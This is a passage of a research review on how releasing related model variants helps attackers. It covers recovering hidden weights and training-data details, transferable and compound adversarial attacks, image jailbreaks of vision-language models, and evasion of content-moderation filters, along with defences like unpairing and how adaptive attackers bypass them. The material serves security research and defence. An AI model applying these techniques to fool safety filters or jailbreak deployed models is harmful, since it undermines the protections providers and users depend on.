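The attack requires the weights of several variants, not just query access, and a source model that is still secret. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer that had aligned several variants of a model with LoRA and published them while withholding the source. No such case seems to have come to light since.

The closest setting in recent work is a phone that stores one general model and a small LoRA adapter for each task. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this setting and still describes Spectral DeTuning as the state-of-the-art method for recovering weights. The defence moves the four strongest directions in each of the general model's matrices into the adapters, then locks the strongest part of each adapter in the phone's secure hardware. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the recovery error stayed high as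 the number of adapters grew, because the unprotected files lacked the most important part of the general model. The protection added less than 1 percent to the running time.

However, a phone needs the locked parts to run a task, and it can use them to rebuild the full variant for that task. An attacker who extracted the keys for several adapters would have the same kind of variants that Horwitz and colleagues attacked. Ahn and colleagues treat key theft as out of scope.

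Full fine-tuning protects much better against this attack because the changes it makes can have any rank. Every possible source then fits every variant, so further releases do not narrow the choice. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared 13 pairs of published models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that between 91 and 99 percent of the possible directions in each change were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest one.

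These changes do have some structure, though. In one matrix of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B model, *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) found 30 directions that stood out from random noise and 3,042 that did not. An attacker who removed the strong directions and averaged away the rest would get a rough estimate at best. In a small Qwen model that Altaf fine-tuned on instructions, it took 54 percent of the directions to account for 90 percent of the change's squared size.

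Very small updates may be an exception. In OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, preference training left 39 percent of the stored weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning that followed left 52 percent unchanged. Each stage altered the weights by less than half a percent of their overall size, so a single release after such a stage is already a close numerical copy of the model before it. With several variants, an attacker could also guess that a value found in most of them came from the source model, though no one seems to have tested this.

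### What the change itself discloses

Often the source model is public and an outsider wants to know how a company fine-tuned it. Subtracting the source's weights from the variant's gives the change directly. If the source is private, Spectral DeTuning may be able to recover its weights first.

Comparing weights most easily reveals which model a variant came from. Altaf found that the cosine similarity between the weights of published models was at least 0.99 for ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. One OLMo 2 variant had a similarity of 0.00 with the main published base model, so the two were unrelated. Its similarity with a checkpoint from a later stage of the base model's training was 0.995, which identified the likely parent.

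The size of a change can also reveal how much data the developer used. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on small sets of images and found that fewer images produced larger changes, probably because the model overfitted faster. To estimate the size of an unknown set, they compared the strengths of the directions in each layer's change with those in models they had trained on sets of known size. They found the closest match for each layer and chose the set size that came up most often.

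When the set had between one and six images, the estimate was exactly right 69 percent of the time and off by 0.36 images on average. When the choices were 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 images, it was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. Someone trying to reconstruct the training images could use the estimate to decide when to stop looking. But the attacker has to train comparison models with a similar recipe, and small changes to the recipe can make the estimate less accurate. Adding mirror images to the training data reduced the accuracy from 86 to 60 percent.

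The proportions of different kinds of training data are harder to infer. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) blended the public and fine-tuned weights into 15 intermediate models. It then measured how strongly text from each category in a dataset, such as a news topic, would push each blend towards the fine-tuned model, and trained a small network to turn these measurements into proportions. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. Both are small, old language models, and Huang and colleagues have not tested the method on large modern ones. The attacker also needs samples from the same sources as the training data.

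An outsider may be able to benefit from private training data without having access to it. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used only the original and fine-tuned weights to pick substitute training text from a large public collection. In some cases, a model trained on the substitute text performed almost as well as the published fine-tuned model.

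A model's activations can reveal the subject of its fine-tuning even when it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens, then translated the result into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". When they amplified the average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

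Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five test prompts, the agent identified the broad subject for 91 percent of 33 models. An agent without the clues identified it for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The clues also appeared when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with an ancestor from before its general chat training, so an attacker may not need the immediate parent. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct method, an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own changes in plain language.

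The 33 models all had narrow training on a single theme, which probably made the subject unusually easy to find. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, and specialised training on more varied material left a weaker one. A developer can hide the subject by mixing in other text, but the models sometimes learned the intended material less well when this was done. When the training mix had equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, no agent did more, on average, than name the broad subject. In one small Llama model, adding a tenth as much unrelated text removed the trace, but the model also learned the intended material less well.

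## Does the attacker's advantage keep growing with each release?

An attacker needs several variants to recover a hidden source model, but even one related release can help them fool a protected model. The additional help they get from later releases depends mainly on how much those releases differ from earlier ones.

### Attacks built on several versions at once

Ding and colleagues measured this most directly, using image classifiers. They tested a compound attack, in which an attacker who has the weights of every earlier version prepares adversarial examples on all of them together and uses these against the newest version. For each new version, the researchers made 1,000 altered images that fooled at least one earlier version, then counted how many made the new one give the label the attacker wanted.

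The versions came from hidden training, which gives each one different weaknesses by adding secret images to its training data. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the results when the defender also uses the input filter from Neo, which blocks images that fit a leaked version too closely.

| Versions the attacker holds | Success against the next version | Success with the filter |
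|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 7 | 75.2% | 22.5% |

The gain from each additional leaked version shrank, but unevenly. The second version added 19 points to the attacker's success rate, and the next five added 9, 16, 10, 10 and 4. With the filter, the success rate stopped rising after the fifth leak. A cautious attacker, who submitted only images that fooled every earlier version, succeeded against the eighth version 84 percent of the time without the filter and 28 percent with it.

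The table doesn't isolate the effect of each leak, because the target also changed every time. The provider chose each version from a pool of 50 candidates, always taking the one that best resisted attacks built on the earlier versions. This used up the most resistant candidates first, so the later targets may have been weaker.

However, attacks built on a single earlier version did not become steadily more successful along the sequence. They probably would have if the later versions were simply weaker. The provider also chose the eighth version from 43 candidates because it was the hardest to fool, so the other 42 would probably have done no better against an attacker with seven leaked versions.

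### Versions that are more alike

When versions are more alike, the attacker gains most from the first leak. If versions differ only in Neo's randomly chosen images and the filter is off, one leak is usually enough to fool the next version. Ding and colleagues found that compound attacks on such versions succeeded more than 90 percent of the time from the third version onwards, and 99.9 percent of the time against the eighth, so later leaks could add very little. Turning the filter on reduced the success rate against the eighth version to 56 percent, still more than twice the rate for hidden training with the same filter.

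The attacker's success rate rises most steeply against the better-protected versions because it starts much lower. A provider that looked only at how much the seventh leak raises that rate would wrongly prefer the random images.

Hidden training was less effective when the provider protected three categories instead of one. With three protected, compound attacks on the eighth version succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filter and 27 percent with it.

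Hidden training also did better than TRS, an existing method that trains a set of models together so they share fewer weaknesses. TRS was slower, taking more than 100 minutes for one pass through the CIFAR-10 data with eight models, compared with 29 minutes for all 50 hidden-training candidates. With TRS, the provider would also have to decide in advance how many versions it will ever need.

### What the linear example shows

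Ding and colleagues also proved a limit on compound attacks for their linear example, in which each version draws a straight boundary between two classes. The limit rises with the number of versions. Their table gives it as 0 for two versions, 0.17 for four, 0.37 for six and 0.40 for eight, but the calculation in their appendix gives 0.32 for six, 0.37 for eight and 0.40 for ten. The appendix's figures are correct, since they match the areas of the regions.

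The proof starts from the pair of versions that share no weaknesses, each with an attackable region of area 61.39. Every later version copies the slope of one of them but shifts the boundary so that its own attackable region is smaller. The example allows a shift of at most 12 units:

- With four versions, the third and fourth can both use the full shift. Each has a region of area 21.4, so transfer is 21.4/(61.39 + 61.39) = 0.17.
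- With eight versions, the six later ones have to share the range, with shifts of 4, 8 and 12. The largest of their regions has an area of 45.8, so the worst case is 45.8/122.78 = 0.37.

All the later regions lie inside the first two, so the attacker learns no new weaknesses after the second version. The limit rises only because the provider has to fit more versions into the same range. As with the first pair, hidden training could not produce these boundaries, so the example can't explain the rise on CIFAR-10.

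### A rate that can fall as the attacker learns more

The formula behind these figures can also mislead. It defines compound transfer as

area where the target's attackable region overlaps the known regions / total area of the known regions

The rate's denominator is everything the attacker could try, so the rate can fall even as the attacker learns more of the target's weaknesses. Suppose the target's region has an area of 12, and the known regions have a total area of 10, of which 4 overlaps the target's region. Another leak raises the total to 20 and the overlap to 6. The rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but the share of the target's region that the attacker knows rises from a third to a half.

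In the linear example, the third version's region lies inside the first version's, so an attacker with the first version knows every weakness of the third. Yet with four versions, the formula gives a rate of only 0.17. An attacker who picked inputs at random from the known regions and could keep trying would succeed after about six tries on average.

The CIFAR-10 experiment likewise counts the share of prepared images that work. This is the right measure if the provider bans an account after one failed attempt. But an attacker who can submit several altered copies of a picture and needs only one to work could succeed more than 75 percent of the time.

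### Independent releases and duplicates

In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sequence, an attack built on one version fooled another 19 percent of the time on average. Suppose an attacker has seven leaked versions and makes one attempt with each. If every attempt has an independent 19 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.81⁷ = 0.77

If the seven versions are copies of one model, the attempts all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success stays at 19 percent. If four of them are copies of one another and the other three are independent, the attacker has in effect four independent attempts, and the chance is 57 percent.

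The result for independent versions is close to the measured 75 percent, but it does not explain the experiment, because the attacker submitted one image prepared on all seven versions rather than seven separate images. Real attempts on the same picture are also unlikely to be independent, because some pictures are easier to alter than others. The calculation only shows how much the result depends on whether the versions fail together.

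The gradient formula gives a similar result for a single attack that combines several surrogates. Suppose each of n surrogates has a gradient whose cosine with the target's is c. Call the part of each gradient that is at right angles to the target's its error, and let ρ be the cosine between the errors of any two surrogates. If the gradients have equal length, the cosine between their average and the target's gradient is

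c / √(c² + (1 − c²) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)

The table gives this cosine when c is 0.5.

| Surrogates | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Similar errors (ρ = 0.5) | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Eight surrogates with similar errors are slightly less useful than two with unrelated errors, and adding more surrogates with similar errors cannot raise the cosine above 0.63. No one seems to have measured how similar the errors of successive updates are.

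### Scaling up to 64 surrogates

Many more experiments have used unrelated public models as surrogates. The largest test is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They drew between 1 and 64 surrogates from public collections of image classifiers and tried to make seven other classifiers give a chosen wrong label. The success rate followed

success rate = α × log(T) + C

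where T is the number of surrogates and α and C are constants that depend on the target and the attack. Every doubling of T therefore adds the same amount. If a doubling adds 8 points, the second surrogate adds 8 points by itself, while the last 32 of 64 add 8 points between them, or a quarter of a point each. The attacker's advantage keeps growing, but each new model adds less and less.

The attack's success rate has to level off eventually because it cannot exceed 100 percent. When any wrong answer counted as a success, Liu and colleagues had to limit changes to 2/255 per pixel value to keep the rate from levelling off at 100 percent. With few surrogates, the results also varied widely depending on which models they picked.

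The same pattern appeared against six defended classifiers and against models that accept both images and text. A further test used 12 public versions of the image encoder CLIP to attack commercial models. Of the images altered by up to 16/255 to make GPT-4o mention a cat, 99 percent worked, compared with 52 percent of those meant to make it mention a car.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the attack approaches the best possible one as T grows. They treat the proof only as motivation because it assumes that the attacker draws the surrogates independently, while the real ones were all trained on the same image collection, ImageNet. The law also depends on how the attacker combines the models. When the attack simply averaged many gradients, the gradients largely cancelled out, and the success rate still rose but fell short of the line that better methods followed.

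### Choosing among surrogates

Using more models takes more computation, but an attacker with a long list of releases can avoid most of the increase. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built attacks in ten steps with 20 public classifiers available. Using the same four models at every step gave an average success rate of 72.6 percent against eight targets. Drawing a new random four at each step raised this to 88.4 percent with the same amount of computation. Using all 20 at every step gave 93.2 percent but took five times as much computation.

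An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to learn which surrogates to rely on. In Cai, Song and colleagues' (2022) *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, the attacker gives each surrogate a weight, prepares an image using the weighted set, and adjusts the weights after seeing the target's output. With 20 surrogates, this raised the success rate against the classifier VGG-19 from 54 percent on the first query to 96 percent within 50 queries. Attacks with only four surrogates succeeded much less often.

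Cai and colleagues state that their method needs a diverse set of surrogates. If the surrogates were near-copies, changing the weight given to each would hardly change the image. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) selects surrogates for diversity, starting with the two models whose gradients are least alike and then adding those least similar to the ones already chosen. This closely resembles the provider's strategy in hidden training, except that here the attacker benefits from the differences.

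*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tested attacks using four, six and eight surrogate models, and every attack improved as the number rose. One of these attacks, CSA, uses several training checkpoints (saved stages of training) from each model. Its success rate rose even though the total stayed at 28 checkpoints, which suggests that spreading a fixed number of checkpoints over more distinct models helps. But the added models also had new designs, so the test doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of the individual surrogates' quality.

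### Do public models already provide most of the gain?

If attacks built on unrelated public models already fool a target most of the time, releasing another closely related model can't raise the success rate much. This may now be true of attacks that make a model misdescribe an image. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images using public CLIP encoders and tested them on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They counted an attack as successful if the model described the altered image much as it would have described a different picture chosen by the attacker.

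| Public encoders used | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 (two different pairs) | 70.3% and 74.9% |
| 3 | 81.4% |
| 4 | 82.2% |

Adding the fourth encoder raised the success rate by less than a percentage point. It had the same design as one of the first three but different training data, which fits the idea that an attacker gains little from a close relative of a model they already have. A better attack method made a much larger difference, since an earlier method had succeeded only 39.7 percent of the time with the same three encoders.

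The new attack also worked against content moderation, the kind of task that on-device filters perform. It cut GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe images from 76.3 to 9.1 percent.

Given these results, a sibling release could raise the success rate by at most 18 points. When Nie and colleagues halved the permitted change, the average success rate fell to 47.7 percent, so a sibling could add more under that tighter limit. A close copy can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs, even when unrelated models already work well, as quantised copies did in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

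For jailbreaks hidden in images, related models may matter much more. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would make a model answer harmful requests. They prepared images on three sets of eight models, none chosen for similarity to a particular target. The images worked on all eight models in the set they were prepared on, but on no model outside it.

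They then tested nine closely related models. One was a base model, and each of the others differed from it in one respect, such as extra training data or more passes through the same data. They attacked each model with images prepared on one, two or eight of the others. For eight of the nine targets, the attack improved as they used more models to prepare the images, and it came close to the highest possible score with all eight. No attack transferred to the remaining target, whose training had an additional stage.

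This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring what repeated releases add. The smaller set contained the two surrogates closest to the target, so the attack improved even though the added models were less similar to it. But Schaeffer and colleagues tested only three set sizes, so they could not tell whether the fifth sibling added as much as the second. The attacker also sometimes had models from both earlier and later in training than the target, whereas someone attacking a provider's newest version would have only earlier ones.

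The two studies differ in what the attack has to achieve. To make a model misdescribe a picture, an attacker mainly has to fool its image encoder, and public encoders are good substitutes for that part. A jailbreak also has to change how the language model responds. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the connection between the image encoder and the language model mattered because the additional training stage affected it. Extra sibling models may therefore help little with misdescription attacks but a lot with jailbreaks, although newer methods could also make image jailbreaks transfer better from unrelated models.

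An attacker may also be able to make closely related models without waiting for new releases. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, describes a method called LGV that trains one surrogate further at a high learning rate and saves several models along the way. Attacking these models in random order improves transfer. If this works as well as having the provider's own updates, the attacker can get much of the benefit of later releases from the first one.

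No study seems to have tested this with a provider's real updates. To do so, researchers could keep one target model fixed, give an attacker the earlier versions one at a time in order of release, and measure how the success rate and the number of queries change with each added version. For comparison, they would give other attackers the same number of unrelated public models, or the same number of sibling models made from the first release. They could run the experiment on a family of open-weight models by treating the newest version's weights as private.

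## Does fine-tuning a model before release remove the risk?

A provider cannot stop attackers from using unrelated models as surrogates, but it can change its own model before releasing it. In tests, fine-tuning that only continued training on the same task gave little protection. Fine-tuning works better when the provider also trains the released model to differ from the protected one, but how much better depends on the task and on whether attackers adapt.

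### Ordinary fine-tuning

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 ResNet50 for another 200 epochs (passes through the training data), saved a copy every ten epochs, and used each copy as a surrogate for the original. The relative fooling rate under FGSM, the single-step attack, fell from 0.82 to 0.54. Under PGD, which takes many steps, the rate stayed near 1.0. The query attack succeeded as often as before, and the average number of queries rose only from about 20 to 70.

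Training the original had also taken 200 epochs, so the provider could have trained a new model from scratch with about the same computation. A model trained from scratch was a much poorer surrogate, and attacks that used one took 864 queries on average. Fine-tuning probably protects less because it starts from weights that already fit the data, so further training hardly moves the model's decision boundaries.

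### Training the released model to differ

Similarity-unpairing, the defence that Hong and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = classification loss of the released model + λ × similarity between the released and protected models

The first term keeps the released model accurate, and the weight λ sets how strongly the second term reduces the similarity between the two models. Similarity is a cosine averaged over training images, and the provider can compute it from the models' outputs, their activations just before the final layer, or their input gradients. The fine-tuning took 20 epochs, a tenth as many as the original training.

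*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an earlier test of this idea on 16 pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. When the researchers trained both members of a pair to have gradients perpendicular to each other, the median transfer rate was about 17 percent, compared with 92 percent for pairs with parallel gradients. Hong and colleagues' problem is harder because the provider can change only one of the two models.

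The table shows their results for a full-size ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Fooling rate, FGSM | Fooling rate, PGD | Average queries | Query attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 29 | 100% |
| Activations, λ = 1 | 91% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 17 | 100% |
| Outputs, λ = 1 | 90% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 664 | 86% |
| Input gradients, λ = 0.1 | 91% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 135 | 100% |
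| Input gradients, λ = 1 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 3,412 | 15% |
| Input gradients, λ = 10 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.86 | 192 | 97% |

Penalising input gradients works best because attacks follow these gradients, and the penalty acts directly on the cosine in the transfer formula. A penalty on outputs conflicts with accuracy, since both models have to give the right category the highest score. The activation penalty probably fails because a network can rearrange its internal features and reverse the rearrangement in its final layer. This changes the activations but not how the model responds to altered images.

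Both protection and accuracy depend heavily on λ. At 0.1 the multi-step attack still transferred perfectly, while at 10 the model lost 19 points of accuracy and most of the protection. A provider therefore has to try several values and attack each resulting model.

At λ = 10, the fooling rate was low under FGSM but high under PGD. This suggests that the two models' gradients differed at the original image but became similar again a few steps away, where the training had not penalised similarity. *TRS* (2021) introduced the ensemble-training method that Ding and colleagues compared with hidden training. It proves that perpendicular gradients alone do not guarantee low transfer, because two decision boundaries can lie very close together while the gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Its guarantee of low transfer also requires smooth models, whose gradients change little between nearby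 inputs, and similarity-unpairing has no term for smoothness.

Another weakness of the penalty is that a cosine can be negative, so the loss keeps falling until the gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who discovers this can reverse the released model's gradient. Averaging over images can also hide the problem, since strong positive and negative cosines on different images may cancel out. Penalising the square of each cosine would push the gradients towards right angles instead.

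### How to read the 15 percent figure

The attacker succeeded less often with the best unpaired model (15 percent) than with no released model (28 percent). An attacker who noticed this could ignore the release and return to 28 percent, so the difference shows a weakness in the attack.

P-RGF, the query attack in these tests, should avoid this problem. The attack, introduced in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019), estimates the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and reverses the surrogate's gradient if the cosine is negative. It then uses the cosine to set how much it relies on the surrogate. For a CIFAR-10 image and ten queries per estimate, it ignores the surrogate if the cosine is below about 0.018 and uses only the surrogate's gradient if it is above about 0.078. But it estimates the cosine from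 a limited number of queries, and errors in that estimate may explain why the unpaired model misled the attack.

Penalising outputs and input gradients together gave more plausible results. With the gradient weight set to 1, the query attack succeeded 32 to 39 percent of the time, slightly more often than with no release.

Unpairing also does not protect against surrogates that attackers train themselves. If an attacker can train one on CIFAR-10, unpairing can remove at most the 18 points that an unprotected copy would add.

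### Before, after or during compression

The 15 percent result was for a full-size model, which a provider would still have to compress before putting it on a phone. Hong and colleagues tried unpairing before and after compression. The table gives the query attack's success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Released model | No unpairing | Unpairing before | Unpairing after |
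|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised, CIFAR-10 | 100% (14) | 80% (902) | 74% (1,132) |
| Pruned, CIFAR-10 | 100% (20) | 83% (744) | 81% (881) |
| Distilled ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85% (752) | 94% (414) | 43% (2,337) |
| Distilled NASNet, CIFAR-10 | 62% (1,714) | 79% (1,052) | 78% (1,114) |
| Quantised, ImageNet | 100% (13) | 99% (141) | 97% (240) |
| Pruned, ImageNet | 100% (12) | 99% (148) | 98% (64) |

Unpairing a model after compressing it usually worked better than unpairing it first. Quantising an already unpaired CIFAR-10 model cut its accuracy to 68 percent, compared with 91 percent when unpairing came last. Pruning could remove only 30 to 40 percent of an unpaired model's connections before accuracy suffered, rather than half.

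Combining unpairing with quantisation reduced accuracy to 47 percent, and combining it with pruning reduced accuracy to about 20 percent. Hong and colleagues explain that it is extremely difficult to give one set of weights very different gradients at 32-bit and 8-bit precision while keeping both versions accurate. Combining unpairing with distillation kept the small models accurate but made them better surrogates for attacks, which succeeded 94 percent of the time with ResNet18 and 86 percent with NASNet.

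The paper's text says that unpairing can reduce vulnerability in all three distillation settings, but its table contradicts this. Of the six combinations of network and timing, only a ResNet18 unpaired after distillation was a worse surrogate than its undefended counterpart. It was also the only one to lose accuracy, falling from 88 to 84 percent. The other five became more accurate and more useful to the attacker, perhaps because the extra training brought them closer to the server model.

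Results for other small models were also mixed. Unpairing reduced the attacker's success from 89 to 75 percent for a MobileNetV2 that Hong and colleagues had trained from scratch, but raised it from 67 to 73 percent for a SqueezeNet. For a sub-network that shared the server model's weights, success fell only from 100 to 97 percent, although the average number of queries rose from 28 to 220.

### Weaker protection on ImageNet

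For quantised models, unpairing met its goal on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Attacks using the defended CIFAR-10 copy succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for attacks using an independently trained surrogate. On ImageNet, attacks using the defended copy succeeded 97 percent of the time with 240 queries, while those using an independent surrogate succeeded 87 percent of the time with 650. Publishing the defended ImageNet model would therefore still have helped an attacker who could train a surrogate.

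This weakens Hong and colleagues' conclusion that a little fine-tuning can mitigate the risk. They also unpaired a full-size ImageNet model for 25 epochs, but PGD still had a fooling rate of 0.9, and the query attack needed about 170 queries. They believe different training settings, such as a higher learning rate, could reduce the vulnerability to the level of an independent model, but they did not demonstrate this.

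Image size may be part of the reason, because random trial directions reveal less about the gradient when an image has more values. A leftover cosine of 0.1 gives about as much information as 31 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, but about as much as 1,500 on an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. Image size cannot be the whole explanation, because PGD sends no queries and still had a fooling rate of 0.91 with the quantised ImageNet copy. The models' gradients must still have had a lot in common.

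### Comparison with adversarial training

A provider could instead train the released model on adversarial examples and leave the server model as it is. Hong and colleagues tried this with five networks. The query attack succeeded against them 44 to 59 percent of the time, and their accuracy was 75 to 83 percent. A ResNet50 unpaired on both outputs and gradients did better on both measures, with a 34 percent attack success rate and 93 percent accuracy.

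However, the unpaired model in that comparison was full-size, while some of the robust networks were compact. Comparing two distilled ResNet18 models is fairer. Attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time against the one unpaired after distillation, which was 84 percent accurate. The one trained with a robust distillation method was almost as well protected, with a 44 percent attack success rate, but was only 72 percent accurate.

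*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that adversarial training has two opposing effects on a surrogate. It makes the surrogate smoother, which helps attacks transfer, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less like the target's, which hinders transfer. With mild adversarial training, the gain in smoothness is larger and attacks transfer better, but with stronger training the loss of similarity outweighs that gain. A provider that trained its release only lightly on adversarial examples could therefore make attacks transfer better. This trade-off may help explain why *Defense That Attacks* reported better transfer from robust models while Hong and colleagues found worse transfer.

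The protection also depends on a mismatch in defenses between the two models. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) likewise reports that attacks did better, on average, when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended.

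Hong and colleagues' results with a robust server model fit this pattern. Small models made by ordinary distillation hardly helped the attacker, raising the success rate from 23 percent without a surrogate to 25 and 26 percent. Small models trained on adversarial examples raised it to between 43 and 48 percent. A provider that makes both models robust therefore loses some of the benefit of having two different models.

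### Attackers who know about the defence

Hong and colleagues tested their defence against standard attacks but reported no tests, even in their appendices, against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. They left open whether a stronger attack could get around it.

Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Magika, the file-type classifier that Gmail used. They fine-tuned the public model for ten epochs to make its input gradients differ from the private model's, with little effect on accuracy. This unpairing reduced the transfer of attacks from the public model. The attacker then applied the same defence to the public model several times and prepared attacks on all the resulting versions together. The more versions the attacker trained, the smaller the changes to a file had to be to fool the private model. They concluded that unpairing has some benefit in limited settings but that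 a well-resourced attacker can probably bypass it.

Defences that change the private model can have the same weakness. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) trained private speech recognisers to resist attacks developed on their public parent model. These attacks caused a word error rate of 24 percent in one Polish model, compared with 87 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who repeated the defence training on other data raised the rate to 44 percent.

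An attacker might also weaken unpairing by smoothing the released model's gradient. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that averaging a surrogate's gradient over many points near the input improved transfer, because it removed small-scale noise specific to that model. If unpairing mainly adds this kind of noise, averaging could remove part of the protection. No one seems to have tried this on an unpaired model.

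For Gmail, Nasr and colleagues instead changed the private model, training it on inputs scrambled with a secret key. In their tests, this greatly reduced attack transfer, even from hundreds of substitute models, and Google then deployed the defence. The approach does not meet Hong and colleagues' requirement that the server model stay fixed, but it can help after an unprotected model is already public. Unpairing a later release cannot help in that case, because attackers can keep using the old copy. Nasr and colleagues do not know whether scrambling would work on harder tasks without a large loss of accuracy.

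### Whether several defended releases break the defence

The attacker in the Magika test had to train the extra unpaired versions. If a provider published several, an attacker could use those instead. No one seems to have tested this with a provider's own releases, but the previous section's formula for averaging several surrogates' gradients gives a simple model of when the extra versions would help an attacker.

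Suppose each released model's input gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, and call the rest of it noise. The table shows the cosine between the target's gradient and the average of the released models' gradients, first when the noise in different releases is unrelated and then when the noise in any two releases has a cosine of 0.5. The last column covers releases whose gradients have no component in common with the target's.

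| Defended releases | Unrelated noise | Similar noise | No common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0 |

These figures are calculated from assumptions, not measured in experiments. Under these assumptions, a release can look safe by itself and still add to the attacker's advantage. Together, sixteen defended releases with unrelated noise would come close to Hong and colleagues' threshold of about 0.4, although each alone would be far below it.

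Simply averaging the surrogates' gradients fails if some have a cosine of +0.1 with the target's gradient and others −0.1, because the useful parts cancel. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best direction an attacker can build from several surrogates is the target's gradient projected onto the space that their gradients span. The attacker can avoid the cancellation by approximating this projection, using queries to measure the target's slope along each independent direction and weighting the directions accordingly.

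With 16 releases, 16 slope measurements would restore the cosine to 0.37. Measuring slopes along 16 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image would give only about 0.07. Ma and colleagues also adapted the method to targets that return only a category, so hiding confidence scores would not fully prevent the attack.

The averaging model assumes a fixed target. If the provider updates the server model along with each release, older releases may share less with the new target, which would reduce the gain from averaging. The noise in different releases is also unlikely to be completely unrelated, since the releases all come from one provider and probably share training data.

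A provider could use this by deriving each new release from the previous unpaired one instead of unpairing a fresh copy of the server model each time. The noise would then probably stay similar, and extra releases would help an attacker little. Because the provider has every model's weights, it could also combine the gradients of all its past releases before publishing and measure the cosine between the result and the server model's gradient. Testing only the newest release would miss any advantage an attacker gains by combining releases.

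## Do models fine-tuned from a public release inherit its weaknesses?

When a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private, an attacker who knows which public model the company used can develop attacks on that model and try them on the private one. Many of these attacks work, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of the original model intact. How many work depends on the attack and on what the company did during fine-tuning.

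### Early evidence from image models

Researchers first studied this problem with image classifiers. Companies often build these by adding a small classifier to a public image encoder. The attack in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) exploited this practice and needed only a few queries to the target. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes an attacker who uses the public encoder to compute one fixed change to images, meant to fool any classifier built on that encoder, whatever its task.

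*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found, in more than 20,000 comparisons, that attacks using only the public model's weights did significantly better than attacks that relied on querying the fine-tuned model, and came close to attacks that used the fine-tuned model's own weights. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found that fine-tuning only a few weights left the fine-tuned model's features closer to the original's, which suggests that such models are easier to attack.

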